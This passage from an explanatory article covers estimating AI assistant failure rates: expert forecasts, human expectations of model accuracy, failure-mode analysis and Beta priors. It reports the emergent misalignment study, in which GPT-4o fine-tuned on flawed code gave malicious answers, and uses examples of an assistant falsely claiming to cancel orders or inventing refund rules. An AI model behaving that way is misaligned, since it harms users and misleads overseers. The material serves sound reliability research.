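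All the groups expected language models to help, but the trial found no significant difference. Only about four people in the half of the trial with language models succeeded (5.2%), so the true success rate with language models is uncertain. The Wilson interval is roughly 2% to 13%, which still excludes every group's median forecast.

The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work and had the largest errors, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Skill in forecasting may matter more than knowledge of the subject, though Parry and colleagues warn against concluding this from one noisy result. The virologists may also have found it hard to imagine how a beginner would struggle with tasks they did routinely, which would not necessarily affect their judgement of a language model's answers.

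### A failure that researchers did not expect

People can also fail to foresee a failure at all. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as whom to invite to a dinner party. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

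Evans told AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research, that the team had found emergent misalignment by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. Before publishing, the team asked other people to predict the result. Evans called this "a little survey" in an interview by Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, and said that people had not expected the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, cites the survey as evidence that the result was highly unexpected.

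The survey is evidence that researchers had overlooked a failure mode, as the hospital teams overlooked omitted doses. It doesn't show how accurately the researchers would have estimated the rate if they had known about the failure. Any estimate would also have depended on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time on questions the team had fixed in advance, and about 20% of the time on a smaller set chosen because the behaviour was common there. Evans recalled that a later model, GPT-4.1, gave many more such answers to the smaller set, perhaps 60%, but was unsure of the figure.

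### Predicting which questions a model will get wrong

Users make informal predictions about a model whenever they decide what to ask it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people make such predictions. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could change the estimate. The questions covered 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

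For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, they could change it in the wrong direction. For example, people who saw Llama 2 correctly track the positions of players in a football match became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate people's estimates, and used it to compare those estimates with the answers of eight language models. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched expectations best for someone who relies on a model when a correct answer seems more likely than not, and worst for someone who requires at least a 99% chance. They conclude that people can become overconfident about larger models, which does the most damage where mistakes are serious.

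The difference at the 99% level was small, with scores of 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca, the weakest model at the lower threshold. At that level, the score is close to the average chance of error that people assign to questions the model gets wrong, so for both models people would have given those questions a little over a 60% chance of a correct answer. The result is stronger evidence that people can't tell which questions a model will get wrong than that they do worse with larger models. All eight models are also now old.

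These predictions concern a model's ability to answer individual test questions, and nobody in the study estimated how often a model would fail in deployment. But the study suggests one way people's beliefs about a model can change its failure rate. If users give a model harder work because they trust it more, the input distribution depends on the model.

Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and 5% of users' questions are hard. Its failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 2.5%. A new version fails on only 0.5% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones. Users are impressed, and soon 20% of their questions are hard. The failure rate is now 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.4%, even though the new version is better at both kinds of question. Testing the new version on messages sent before its release would have given an estimate of about 1.5%.

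### Where expert judgement is useful

A tester can't count a failure that nobody has defined, and the hospital studies support using experts to list failure modes. The teams' lists covered 13 of 22 incidents in one study and 25 of 38 in the other. Because those lists were incomplete, the shop should add to its own by reading a random sample of answers and customers' complaints. It should also ask at each step what happens if the assistant does nothing.

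Experts' estimates can also disagree because they define the failure differently. When Gilmore and Rowbottom's team discussed the failure modes on which their scores differed most, they found that members had often pictured different versions of the same failure. One person had imagined a severe but unlikely error, and another a mild and common one. The team resolved this by agreeing on one version or splitting the failure mode in two. If one member of the shop's staff puts invented refund rules at 0.1% and another at 5%, they may have different definitions in mind, and the shop should settle on one before it counts failures.

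Teams also need experts to judge severity, which a failure rate doesn't measure. Past incidents are an incomplete guide, since the failures that people notice and correct may be less harmful than those that get through. The hospital teams rated severity much higher than it was in the incident reports, but they were imagining what could happen, while the reports described actual outcomes. A team should therefore state whether its severity score refers to the worst case or a typical one.

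Experts find detectability harder to judge than severity or occurrence. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, specialists from several institutions had more trouble agreeing on it, even after discussion. The shop can measure detectability directly by planting 50 invented rules among the answers its staff review and counting how many they catch. Kim and colleagues describe a similar exercise in which physicists checked treatment plans containing deliberate errors. A single check missed so many that the failures as a group deserved the worst detectability score, although some kinds deserved a better one.

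### Combining an estimate with a count

An expert's estimate can still improve a measured failure rate when there is little data. The usual method is to treat the estimate as if it came from an earlier, smaller test. Suppose the shop's staff think that the assistant claims to have cancelled an order when it has not in about 2% of conversations about cancellations. The shop decides that this opinion is worth as much as a test of 100 conversations with two failures. It then tests 1,000 conversations and finds three. Adding the two together gives

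(2 + 3) / (100 + 1,000) = 5/1,100, or about 0.45%.

In statistical terms, the opinion is a *Beta prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. A Beta distribution with parameters a and b has a mean of a/(a + b). Two failures and 98 successes correspond to a = 2 and b = 98. After a test with f failures and s successes, the distribution is still a Beta, with parameters a + f and b + s. Here the new parameters are 5 and 1,095.

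The combined estimate is a weighted average of the staff's 2% and the measured 0.3%. The test has ten times the weight because it is ten times as large. The 95% credible interval runs from about 0.15% to 0.93%.

The result depends on how much the shop trusts its staff. If it treats their opinion as equal to 1,000 conversations with 20 failures, the combined estimate is 23/2,000, or 1.15%, more than twice as high. To choose the weight, the shop can check what range each prior implies. A prior of two failures in 100 gives a 95% range of about 0.25% to 5.5%, so the true rate could be an eighth of the staff's 2% estimate or nearly three times it. A prior of 20 in 1,000 gives a range of only about 1.2% to 3%. The wider range is more realistic, because the radiotherapy panel was off by a factor of three for one clinic and the median forecaster in the laboratory trial was off by a factor of five.

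The shop should also check whether the test contradicts the prior before combining them. If the weaker prior is right, the chance of finding three or fewer failures in 1,000 conversations is about 7%, which is not low enough to reject the prior. With the stronger prior, the chance is about 0.02%. In that case, the staff were almost certainly wrong, or they were thinking of a different failure or kind of conversation, and averaging their estimate with the test result would hide the problem.

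A prior based on opinion works badly for very rare failures. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the shop uses the prior of two failures in 100. A test of 10,000 conversations will probably contain no failures, which would make the combined estimate 2/10,100, about 20 times the true rate. After 200,000 conversations and the expected two failures, the estimate will still be about twice the true rate.

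A measured rate for the previous version of the shop's assistant is usually a safer prior than opinion. For example, OpenAI's production rates for GPT-5.2 predicted those for GPT-5.4 with a median error of about 1.5. The shop should still give the old count less weight than its sample size suggests, because the new version may behave differently. If the old version failed 14 times in 2,000 answers, the shop could count this as 1.4 failures in 200. If the new version then fails 12 times in 1,000 answers, the combined estimate is 13.4/1,200, or about 1.1%, close to the 1.2% from the new test alone.
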